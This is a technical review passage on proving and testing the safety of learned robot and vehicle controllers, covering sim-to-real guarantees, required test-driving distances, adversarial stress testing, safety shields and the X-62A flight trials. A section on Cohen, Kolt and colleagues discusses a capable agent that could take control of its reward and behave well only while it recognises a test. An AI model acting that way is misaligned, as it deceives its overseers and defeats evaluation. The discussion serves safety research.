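After the move from simulation to hardware, a robot can still do its task yet break a safety limit that it kept in simulation. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to follow speed and turning commands. Its legs can hit each other before the joints reach their limits, so the researchers counted a cost at every step in which any joint entered the outermost quarter of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit on this cost in simulation. On the real robot, they walked about as well as policies trained with the researchers' own method but greatly exceeded the limit.

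In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn against treating task success as evidence of safety. They accept greater skill or robustness as evidence only if it reduces a particular hazard. They also distinguish formal guarantees, which hold wherever their assumptions do, from statistical evidence and from successful experiments. They find that formal support is still weak for long tasks with a lot of physical contact.

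### Pessimism where simulators disagree

A constrained policy trained with domain randomisation keeps its average cost across simulators within a limit d, but the real machine can exceed d even if every simulator closely matches the machine. In an example like the one As and colleagues use to prove this, a bold action leads to a rewarding but costly state 55% of the time in every simulator, and a cautious action does so 50% of the time. The limit allows 55%, so training chooses the bold action. If both figures are 5 points higher in reality, the bold action breaks the limit and only the cautious one would have met it.

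Their method, SPiDR, adds a margin that depends on the situation. It starts from the bound

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average model error.

The model error is the distance between the next states that the simulators predict and the real ones. L measures how fast the expected future cost changes as the machine moves from one state to a nearby one. Nobody can measure the model error during training, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators instead:

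1. At each training step, the program copies the current state into several simulators with randomly chosen settings.
2. Each simulator applies the policy's action, and the program computes the variance v of the predicted next states.
3. The policy trains on the cost c + λv, with the same limit d as before.

Suppose a fast turn has no safety cost in any simulator, but the simulators' predictions have a variance of 0.02. With λ = 10, each step of the turn uses 0.2 of the safety limit, so a limit of 5 allows 25 steps if we ignore discounting. The planners with learned models described earlier subtract a similar penalty from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. SPiDR instead counts the disagreement between simulators against the safety limit, where reward can't compensate for it.

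As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the penalised limit in simulation also meets the original limit on the real machine if the penalty is at least as large as the model-error term. They connect v with the true error by assuming that the real machine behaves much like the mixture of simulators. Their bound still contains a term for errors that the disagreement doesn't reveal, such as a hazard missing from every simulator.

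In hardware tests, SPiDR kept the walking robot within its joint limit, both with PPO and with another training algorithm. It also met the safety limit on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Ordinary randomisation exceeded that limit and often made the car overshoot the goal. Simpler remedies did not work. In a simulated version of the car task, randomising the throttle over a range four times as wide still left the cost above the limit. Training the real car's policy with a limit of zero reduced its cost, but not enough, because the training algorithm never found a policy that met so strict a limit.

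The choice of λ weakens the claim that the method works without real-world data. As and colleagues advise engineers to start with a large λ on the real machine and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first and most cautious policy is safe if the starting λ is large enough, but engineers have to judge this from what they know about the simulator. The tests also included only five trials for the car and ten for the walking robot. Ten trials of one policy without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 26%.

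A tighter calculation is possible when engineers know where the gap comes from. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, consider a drone policy trained on a simplified model in which the drone takes up any requested tilt at once. On the full model, a conventional controller has to turn the drone to that tilt, which takes time. If the policy leaves the safe region with probability at most δ in the simplified model, it stays safe in the full one with probability at least

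1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement, e₀ is the initial tilt error, α is the share of the error that remains after each step, β is how much a change in the request adds to the error, and D is the total of all changes requested during the flight.

With δ = 1%, L = 0.001 per degree, β = 1, no initial error, and requests that change by 40 degrees in total, the guarantee is 91% for a controller that removes half of the error at each step and 59% for one that removes a tenth. On a flight with ten times as much manoeuvring, the guarantee for the faster controller falls to 19%, and the slower one has no guarantee because the formula gives a negative number. The proof therefore weakens as the task gets longer, like the worst-case bounds for compounding error. It also covers only the gap between two models, and the real drone may differ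 from both.

### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses the case where a safe policy is already running on the real machine and engineers have trained a candidate replacement in simulation. Its method, Dejavu, estimates the candidate's cost on the real machine before the candidate acts there, using only recordings of the current policy.

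It does this by reweighting the recordings. Suppose the present policy takes a tight gap in 10% of merges and the candidate would take it in 20%. Each recorded merge through a tight gap then counts twice, and each recorded wait counts 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, times. For a recording with several actions, the program multiplies their weights. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the present policy to choose each of 50 recorded actions, the recording's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a single run can dominate the average. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates during training if they differ much from the present policy, and it caps each weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments. The present policy must also act partly at random, because recordings contain no information about actions it never takes.

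The program then bets, in effect, against the claim that the candidate breaks the limit. It starts with a capital of 1, and each recorded run multiplies the capital by

1 + b(m − Y),

where Y is the reweighted cost of the run, m is the limit (both scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and b is the size of the bet, which the program chooses before it looks at the run. If the candidate's true average cost is m or more, the capital can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The program approves the candidate when the capital gets there. With α = 5%, the capital has to reach 20. If m is 0.1 and the program always makes the largest bet that Dejavu allows, this takes 56 runs even if none of them has any cost. The program can check the capital after every batch of runs and stop as soon as it is large enough, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

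An unlimited series of tests, each with a 5% chance of error, would eventually approve an unsafe policy. Dejavu avoids this by fixing the total probability of error across all tests. It makes half of that total available at first, then a sixth, a twelfth and so on as new policies go into use, and these fractions add up to 1. Dejavu also reuses a passing candidate's share for the next test, so the tests don't become too strict after many successes. Tangri and Calliess allowed 7.5% for all updates together and 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. With a probability of at least 90%, no policy the method ever releases should then exceed the limit.

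This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's quality, because the test uses only real recordings. A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass. If most of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, halving the margin between a candidate's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the data needed.

"Lifetime" here means the number of updates, not hours of operation. The limit applies to the average discounted cost of a run. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a harm 500 steps into a run has less than 1% of its full weight, so a policy can meet the limit and still crash regularly late in its runs.

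All the experiments ran in simulation, with a second, less favourable simulator standing in for the real world. The three tasks involved a runner that had to stay below a speed limit, a robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and a small grid with slippery ice. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu kept unsafe releases within its allowance and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. An older method of testing candidates on recorded data was safe too, but its policies hardly improved. Dejavu needed a lot of data, using an average of 9.6 million steps on the speed task, which would be 266 hours at ten steps a second.

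The proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap, and capping can only make a candidate look safer than it is. In their own audit, Tangri and Calliess report the share of the total weight that remained after capping. It should have been 1, but it was 0.80 on the speed task, 0.92 on the navigation task and 0.98 on the ice. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step of the speed task, their formula would allow the true cost to exceed the estimate by up to 20, while the limit was 5. The policies stayed safe in the experiment, but the proof does not explain why they did on the speed task.

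### Prediction errors and reachable states

Reachability analysis computes which states a machine could reach over the next K steps and checks whether any are unsafe. This requires a model of the machine and a limit on the model's error. Conformal prediction derives that limit from data. Engineers use the model to predict recorded runs, measure the error on each, and sort the errors by size. With 1,000 runs, the 901st smallest error gives a margin that should cover a new run with at least 90% probability. This holds for any kind of model, as long as the new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones.

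Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine the two in a method called ReCORS. They train a network to predict the machine's next state, draw the conformal margin around each predicted path, and check whether the resulting tube touches an unsafe state. They repeat this for N starting states. If the tube is clear for a share s of them, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

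(s − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where α is the error rate of the conformal margin and δ allows for bad luck in the choice of starting states.

Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every tube is clear, the formula gives a guarantee of only 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, their policies kept a high guarantee for 50 steps or more, while none of the policies trained by five other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. This is progress, but a driving policy that might crash in one of every six 50-step runs would be too dangerous to use. A stricter guarantee needs more data, because the method can't give an error rate below about 1/(n + 1) from n recorded runs. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million per run, engineers would need at least a million recorded runs.

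The researchers tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings, including lane following and drone flight. On the drone tasks, some of the other methods had equally long guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place. A useful test has to measure both safety and task performance, because these drones stayed within their limits without doing their task, while the walking robot at the start of this section did its task but broke its limit.

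### Which assumption would fail first on a public road

Each of these proofs requires future conditions to resemble what engineers already have, which is a family of simulators for SPiDR and a set of recorded runs for Dejavu and ReCORS. On a public road, this assumption would probably fail before any of the more technical ones.

SPiDR's guarantee would be at risk first, since no simulator includes everything a car meets on an ordinary day. Dejavu and ReCORS use real data, so their guarantees would hold until conditions differed from those recorded, perhaps at the first heavy rain. If a margin covers 90% of runs on dry days but 60% on wet ones, and a third of days are wet, it covers 80% of runs overall. Tangri and Calliess list changing conditions as a limitation, along with machines that run continuously and so don't produce the separate, independent runs that the proof needs.

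Releasing a new policy can also change the conditions, because other drivers adapt to it over months. Reweighting accounts only for how they react now.

Engineers can restrict a car to conditions like those in its data, such as dry roads in one district. The proof then applies while the car stays within those conditions, so something has to detect when it leaves them. But Dejavu also needs a safe policy to start from, and a new kind of car doesn't have one. Engineers have to show that the first release is safe in another way, most obviously by driving a long distance without crashing.

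### How far a car must drive

As calculated earlier, a car that fails with probability p on each of n independent trips has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through them all. If this chance is below 5%, a record without failures would be surprising, and we can exclude that value of p with 95% confidence. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The same rule works for distance. A car has to drive about 3 × 800,000 = 2.4 million km without a crash to show that it has fewer than one crash per 800,000 km, which is roughly the American rate for police-reported crashes.

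A car that is safer than the standard can easily fail this test by bad luck. Engineers can decide in advance to tolerate a few crashes, but the car then has to drive further to give the same confidence. The table shows the distance needed and the chance that such a car will pass.

| Crashes tolerated | Distance needed | Car with half the allowed crash rate passes | Car with a tenth of the allowed rate passes |
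|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 million km | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 3.8 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 5.0 million km | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 8.4 million km | 57% | over 99% |

Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. Suppose a car crashes 20% less often than human drivers do. It would have to drive about 115 million km, the distance in which people would have about 144 crashes, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it crashes less often at all.

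Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made this kind of calculation for deaths, which are much rarer than crashes. If there is about one death per 160 million km, a fleet would have to drive 480 million km without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need almost 14 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release and that developers need other methods.

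The calculation is sound, but it assumes that engineers start with no other knowledge and count only the outcome they care about. Near misses and minor collisions happen more often, so they provide information sooner if their relation to serious crashes is known. That relation may differ between a learned planner and a person. For example, a planner might brake late but reliably, and so have many near misses and few crashes.

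### Updates and paired trials

A software update makes the problem harder, because the kilometres driven before it are evidence about a different policy. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in any situation, including ones the engineers didn't intend to change. If they use no other evidence, they have to start counting kilometres again from zero.

Some of the evidence from before a change still applies if developers can show where the behaviour has changed. Suppose a new version drives differently over only 1% of the distance, such as at roundabouts. To keep crashes there below one per 800,000 km of total driving, the car must crash less than once per 8,000 km of roundabout driving, which takes 24,000 failure-free km at roundabouts to demonstrate. The car would have to drive 2.4 million km on ordinary trips to cover that distance at roundabouts, but could do it in weeks on a test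 circuit. Showing that the other 99% is unchanged is difficult, because a car that leaves a roundabout at a different speed also reaches the next junction in a different state.

Dejavu also reuses old recordings, by reweighting them, but it still needs a very large number of trips to show that crashes are rare. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, every other trip has a cost of 0, and the limit is one crash per 10,000 trips. Testing the new version directly would take about 30,000 trips without a crash. With α = 5% and weights capped at 2.7, Dejavu's test would take more than 160,000 recorded trips without a crash, about five times as many. The recorded trips would add no new risk, because the old policy has already driven them.

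Simulation can reduce the amount of real testing if engineers also measure how far the simulator is off. They run a set of trials on a real track, repeat each one in simulation from the same starting positions, and then run many more in simulation alone. The estimate of the real failure rate is

simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a car fails 10% of difficult merges on the track and 10% in simulation, and the two results disagree in 2% of the pairs, equally often in each direction. A single real result then has a variance of 0.09, while the difference within a pair has a variance of 0.02. If simulated trials cost almost nothing, the engineers need less than a quarter as many real trials for the same precision.

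This method works well for failures that are common enough to appear in the pairs. If 500 pairs contain no crashes, simulated or real, then by the 3/n rule the rate of real crashes that the simulator misses could still be as high as 0.6%. Running more simulated trials does not lower that bound.

### Searching for failures

Ordinary testing spends most of its time on uneventful driving. A search can look for trouble instead by controlling the surroundings. In adaptive stress testing, a second program uses reinforcement learning or tree search to choose disturbances, such as sensor errors or the steps of a pedestrian, and receives a reward when the tested system fails. Almost any car will crash if a pedestrian jumps in front of it, so the program also tries to maximise

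ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(xₙ),

where p(x) is the probability of each disturbance in ordinary use. The result is the most likely route to failure that the program can find. It would prefer ten mild disturbances with a probability of 0.3 each, about six in a million together, to one extreme disturbance with a probability of one in a million.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* and found simulated encounters in which a collision avoidance system let aircraft come dangerously close. Researchers later used it to find collisions between a simulated car and pedestrians at a crossing. Engineers can use these examples to identify what to repair, but not to estimate a failure rate, because the search produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real traffic.

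Importance sampling corrects this with the same kind of weights that Dejavu uses. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of every 100,000 encounters on the road, and in one of every ten in the test. Each cut-in in the test gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 1/10,000. If 1,000 test encounters contain 100 cut-ins, five of which end in crashes, the raw crash rate is 0.5%, but the corrected rate is one crash in 2 million encounters, so ordinary testing would take about 2 million encounters to produce one crash.

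In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to create dangerous situations. Most moments of driving have no bearing on a crash and add noise to the learning, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined up the critical ones, much as Gigaflow's training program discards uneventful steps. They tested a real automated car on a track while it reacted to simulated traffic, and reported that the method reduced the testing needed by several orders of magnitude without biasing the estimated crash rate.

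That estimate is unbiased only for the assumed traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the traffic model predicts, the estimated rate of such crashes will be a third of the true rate. The search must also give every kind of crash some chance of occurring. If it concentrates on cut-ins and almost never produces a pedestrian behind a parked van, most test runs will contain no crash of that kind, and the estimated rate will usually be too low without any sign of a problem.

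Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial search to four-legged robots in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They trained an attacker to choose sequences of disturbances, including pushes and misleading sensor readings, and found that small but well-timed ones could cause failures in controllers that engineers had considered robust. Random pushes of the same size rarely arrive at the worst moment of a stride, so domain randomisation gives the controller little practice with well-timed ones. Further training against the attacks made the controllers more robust. An attacker may then find a variation, as happened with KataGo, so engineers should repeat the search after every repair.

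### Whether tests can clear a long-term planner

All of these tests assume that a policy behaves in a test as it would in use. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption fails for sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Such an agent might collect the most reward in the long run by taking control of its reward away from people. If it can recognise a test, its best plan is to behave well until the test is over. A test would reveal little unless it gave the agent a real opportunity to take control, which would be dangerous. They conclude that governments should prevent developers from building such agents, because no test could show that they are safe.

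The argument depends on what the agent has learned. Training selects for behaviour that earned reward in the past, but the resulting policy won't necessarily pursue reward by any available means in a new situation. It may have learned only a large set of effective responses. This reply is reasonable but hard to verify for a particular agent, as attempts to read plans from OpenAI Five's memory showed.

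Another reply is that, besides watching an agent's behaviour, engineers can restrict its inputs and actions, test weaker versions first, and extend its use in small steps. These measures should work well as long as the agent can't get around them. But Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that could, and a weaker version may behave well only because it has no chance of getting around the measures.

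The argument doesn't apply to today's driving and walking controllers. Gigaflow's policy, for example, has no memory, no information about engineers or tests, and no action that could affect its training. Extending its effective horizon from five minutes to a day wouldn't change this, because a policy can't plan around things that its inputs and actions don't include.

Such a controller can still behave differently in tests than in deployment without any intention to deceive. If every test track has fresh lane markings and polite traffic, good results there are weak evidence that the controller can handle worn markings and impatient drivers. Engineers can deal with this by varying the tests and holding some back from development.

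The argument becomes more relevant when a general-purpose model directs the machine. Kim and colleagues describe robots that combine controllers with models trained on language and images, which take instructions in words and plan a sequence of subtasks. Such a model may know what a safety test is and may have access to more than motors. Engineers would then have to examine what the model can find out and influence, as well as how the robot moves.

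## Safeguards that override a learned planner

Testing can't show that a learned planner never proposes a dangerous action, so engineers often add a program that checks each proposed action while the machine runs. A monitor predicts where the action would lead. If a backup controller couldn't bring the machine to safety from there, the monitor blocks the action and the backup takes over. Researchers call the monitor and backup together a shield or a safety filter. Engineers then need safety proofs only for these two parts, which can be much simpler than the planner.

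### The recoverable set of a braking car

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives a clear version of this design. It starts from states in which the machine can safely remain, such as standing still. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can take the machine from it to one of these resting states within N steps, without passing through an unsafe state. At every step, the shield does the following:

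1. It simulates the proposed action to find the next state.
2. It simulates the backup controller from that state for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated machine reaches a resting state safely, the real machine carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

A machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, because the shield approves only actions that lead to another recoverable state. When the shield rejects an action, the machine is still in a state from which the backup controller works. This holds for any planner, even one that chooses its actions at random.

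Suppose a car is approaching a stationary van at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and its brakes respond after 0.3 seconds. For speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, it needs

vτ + v²/(2a) = 4.5 + 14.1 = 18.6 metres

to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. When the van is 21 metres away, the planner proposes to keep going. That would leave 19.5 metres, so the monitor approves. At the next check, keeping going would leave only 18 metres, so the backup controller brakes, and the car stops about 0.9 metres from the van.

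If rain reduces the possible deceleration to 5 metres per second squared but the monitor is still set for 8, it again triggers the brakes 19.5 metres from the van. After the delay, the car has 15 metres left and needs 22.5 to stop, so it hits the van at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 15) = 8.7 metres per second, or 31 km/h. On ice, with a deceleration of 1, it would hit the van at 14 metres per second, only about 1 metre per second slower than when it began braking.

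The proof still holds, but only for a machine whose dynamics match the simulation. If the monitor always assumed ice, it would slow the car down on dry roads too. Bastani also assumes accurate perception. If the sensors miss the van, the monitor simulates the road without it and can approve actions that lead to a collision.

### Four kinds of monitor

Some of the earliest shields are based on rules. Engineers write a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "do not enter the junction until the light is green". A program then works out in advance which actions in each state keep the rule satisfiable, so the shield only has to look up the answer while the machine runs. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this early method works only with a finite set of states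 and actions. The number of states grows very quickly as vehicles are added. If a car has 300 possible states and every other vehicle has 100, there are 30,000 combinations with one other vehicle and 3 trillion with five.

A control barrier function avoids the list. It is a formula h(x) that is positive in safe states x and zero at the edge of the safe set. Suppose the state changes at a rate of f(x) + g(x)u when the machine takes action u. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

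∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −k h(x),

where k is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. So h may fall quickly when the machine is far from the edge, but it may not fall at all once the machine gets there. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's proposal.

For the braking car, ignoring the delay, engineers could use h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the van. With k = 1 per second, the filter would let a car travelling at 15 metres per second accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared when the van is 30 metres away. At the same speed, it would require braking at 3.8 metres per second squared at 22 metres, and at the full 8 at 14.1 metres. The car would therefore slow down more gradually than with an on-off shield.

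Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. If engineers had used the distance d as h, its rate of change would be −v regardless of the braking at that moment. The inequality could then become impossible to satisfy while the van was still some way off.

Reachability analysis can check individual plans while a machine runs, as well as finished policies. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the planner chooses from a family of short trajectories that all end in braking. Before the robot moves, a program computes the region the robot's body could cover on each trajectory, with a margin for how far it might stray from the path. While the robot runs, the safeguard checks whether the region for the chosen trajectory overlaps any obstacles. If it does, the safeguard samples other trajectories and takes the safe one nearest to the planner's choice.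 If it finds none, the robot continues its previous trajectory, which ends in a safe stop.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) replaced the model of the robot with recorded data and a limit on how abruptly its motion can change. They and Shao and colleagues both tested their methods in simulation with stationary obstacles. Shao and colleagues say that no one can guarantee safety if other agents may act maliciously, though their method could use predictions of how other agents will move.

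Bastani's model predictive shielding checks only the state the machine is about to enter, so it doesn't need a full list of states or a barrier formula. The table compares the four safeguards.

| Method | What engineers must know about the machine | What they must assume about others | Computing cost | When no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based shield | A finite model of its states and actions | A list of their possible moves | Exponential in advance, low while running | The program tries to rule out such states in advance, and otherwise can't build the shield |
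| Control barrier function | A formula for its motion, its control limits and a suitable h | Limits on their motion, built into h | A small optimisation at each step | The inequality has no solution, so engineers must add a fallback |
| Reachability analysis | A model or data, with a limit on the error | That they stay still or within predicted regions | High in advance, and growing exponentially with the number of state variables | The machine follows its last safe plan to a stop |
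| Model predictive shielding | An accurate simulator and a backup controller | An accurate prediction of their movements | Up to N simulated steps per decision | The backup controller acts, but without a guarantee |

A machine can run out of safe actions even if its shield works correctly, for example when another car swerves into its path. *FAITH* (2026), a filter for humanoid robots, in such cases looks for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. This is sensible because a collision at walking pace is much better than one at full speed. But a learned network makes the prediction, so it has no formal guarantee.

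### Looking too little or too far ahead

A monitor that checks only a short time ahead can allow an action that leads to a state with no escape. Suppose the braking car's monitor checks only for collisions within the next second. At 15 metres per second, it first intervenes when the van is about 15 metres away. The car needs 18.6 metres to stop even on a dry road, so it hits the van at about 7.5 metres per second.

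A shield can have a much shorter horizon than the planner it supervises, because the monitor only has to look ahead for as long as the backup manoeuvre takes. Here that is the delay plus 15/8 seconds of braking, or about 2.2 seconds. At 30 metres per second it would be about 4 seconds. Gigaflow's effective horizon is five minutes, but a few seconds are enough to protect the car indefinitely if it can safely stay where it stops.

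Looking further ahead causes problems when the monitor assumes the worst case for other people's movements. For example, an oncoming car on a two-lane road might be due to pass with 2 metres to spare. If it can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, it could move half a metre towards the other lane in half a second, 2 metres in one second and 8 metres in two. So the monitor has to allow for a head-on collision with any oncoming car that its own vehicle will meet within the 2.2 seconds it takes to stop. Braking wouldn't rule out a collision, since the oncoming car could hit a stationary one. A monitor that required safety against every possible movement would therefore rule out driving on two-lane roads.

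Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example, in which standing still is the only provably safe action for a car at an urban junction. Engineers often have a model of the car or can estimate one from recorded drives, but they can't be certain what other road users will do.

Engineers therefore have to assume that other people will behave somewhat reasonably. These assumptions have a large effect even when one car simply follows another. If both drive at 15 metres per second and the front car can brake no harder than the rear car, a gap of 4.5 metres is enough to cover the delay. If the front car might stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the gap has to be 18.6 metres. A shield that keeps the smaller gap is safe only if the assumption about the front car's braking is true, while keeping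 the larger gap may lead other drivers to cut in. It seems best to make pessimistic assumptions about the car's own brakes, which engineers can measure, and to test the assumptions about other drivers against recorded traffic.

### Using the value function to recover

Ordinary model predictive shielding can stop a machine from finishing its task. If the planner steers a robot toward a goal behind an obstacle, the backup controller halts the robot in front of the obstacle, the planner proposes the same action again, and the robot gets stuck.

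Banerjee and colleagues' method, dynamic model predictive shielding, looks for a better recovery. When the monitor rejects a proposal, a search program considers sequences of the next n actions and tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is the planner's own learned estimate of the return after the search ends. The search may use only sequences in which every state is recoverable by the original backup controller. The robot carries out the first action and repeats the process at the next step. If the search finds nothing, the original backup controller takes over.

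Suppose the robot can pass the obstacle on the left or on the right. Both routes cost 5 points over the next five steps, but the right-hand route leads to a puddle beyond the range of the search. If the learned value function Q is 10 at the end of the left-hand route and 6 at the end of the right-hand one, and γ is 0.99, the routes score 4.5 and 0.7, so the robot goes left. Q extends the search without making it less safe. An error in Q could send the robot through the puddle, but not into the obstacle, because the recoverability check doesn't use Q.

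Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the loss from imperfect recovery shrinks in proportion to γⁿ. Their experiments used a search depth of n = 5. With γ = 0.99, γ⁵ is still 0.95, so the proof guarantees little at that depth and the quality of Q matters a great deal. Early in training, when Q was poor, a simulated robot that had to pass through two rotating gates got through the first but was stuck at the second for a long time.

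The method still worked much better than ordinary shielding in simulation. Over eight tasks with moving obstacles, it averaged 21 interventions per episode in the results table, compared with 90 for the ordinary shield. These figures match the 76% reduction that Banerjee and colleagues report, but their text gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1. The improvement varied a lot between tasks, and on one of them interventions fell only from 145 to 105. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which has no shield and trains under a limit on average cost, had about four safety violations per episode on the same eight tasks.

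This method would be difficult to use in a real car. The search needs a perfect model of a world without randomness. It also took 0.4 seconds per step, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 6 metres. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce this time considerably. Until then, the car would have to start braking while the search ran, or keep a larger distance from everything.

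### Shields on physical robots

A safety filter can make a robot fail at its task by pushing it into situations its policy has never seen. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compared two filters on real robots running policies learned by imitation. One used a control barrier function, which could move the robot off its planned path and often put it in unfamiliar states from which the policy struggled to recover. The other kept the robot on its path and only slowed it down, and its success rate was 37% higher. The barrier function's failures are a form of the compounding-error problem in which the safeguard causes the first deviation.

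Slowing down doesn't help if something is blocking the path. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) therefore lets the filter move the robot off the path and trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along several routes. This makes the policy more likely to continue the task successfully from wherever the filter moves the robot.

In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Elnagdi (2026) found that shields with fixed settings often made robots so cautious that they learned poorly. He instead used a second learned agent to adjust the shield to the surroundings, which also made the shield's optimisation fail less often. This makes the shield more useful, but it means a learned agent now influences a component that was supposed to be simple enough to trust.

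In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a shield on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot playing a game against a person. The attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the defender had to stop it. The robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The shield came from adversarial training, in which one network learned to keep the robot safe while another learned to make it fail. Fifty times a second, the shield searched for a safe action close to the proposed one, and used a learned fallback if it found none.

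With the filter, the robot avoided safety violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Of the four policies without a filter, the one that did best as attacker avoided violations in six trials in that role and eight as defender. It had been trained in episodes that ended at the first violation. With so few trials, these differences could easily be due to chance. A policy trained with CPO had no violations as defender, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the human, and it never won a round.

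Three failures in 20 trials also show that a learned filter is very different from a proven one. Wu and colleagues' theory assumes a perfect filter, but the filter on the robot was an approximation trained in simulation. They report how often the robot stayed safe but not how often the filter intervened, so the hardware results don't show how much of the safety came from the planner and how much from the filter. *FAITH* provides even less evidence. It describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that recovered from a push while avoiding boxes, and says that these demonstrations came without safety statistics.

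### Learned agents in a modified F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. In September 2023, learned agents flew it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, these were the first flights of their kind, and the programme continued flying in 2024.

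Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said the team began the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). Pilots on board could switch the agents off, but Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* report that they never had to during the dogfights.

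This remarkable record is limited evidence of reliability. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the later flights tested a different system from the earlier ones. Even if all 21 had tested the same software without a takeover, the 3/n rule would exclude only takeover rates above about 14% per flight.

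It is also hard to say how much protection the pilots provided. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A pilot could hardly recognize a mistake and take over in that time. In the closest passes, safety must have depended mostly on the planned separation and the agents' training. The Washington Times (2024) reports that an earlier agent, which won all five of its matches against a human in a simulator, had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Neither the laboratory nor DARPA said who won the real dogfights.

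The conditions were favourable too. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors integrated into its system and did not face uncooperative adversaries. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a separate neural-network flight test, limited flights to clear weather and a band of altitudes that ruled out hitting the ground. Engineers had to plan and simulate every scenario beforehand, and a human pilot would fly the aircraft into and out of the test area.

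In September 2024, the same aircraft carried an automatic safeguard called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre. A number h measures how far this predicted flight stays from the limits. The command to the aircraft is then

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh),

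where β sets how early the safeguard begins to act. With β = 1, it has about 5% of the control when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and all of it when h reaches zero. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the backup manoeuvre has to be one that it can carry on flying from.

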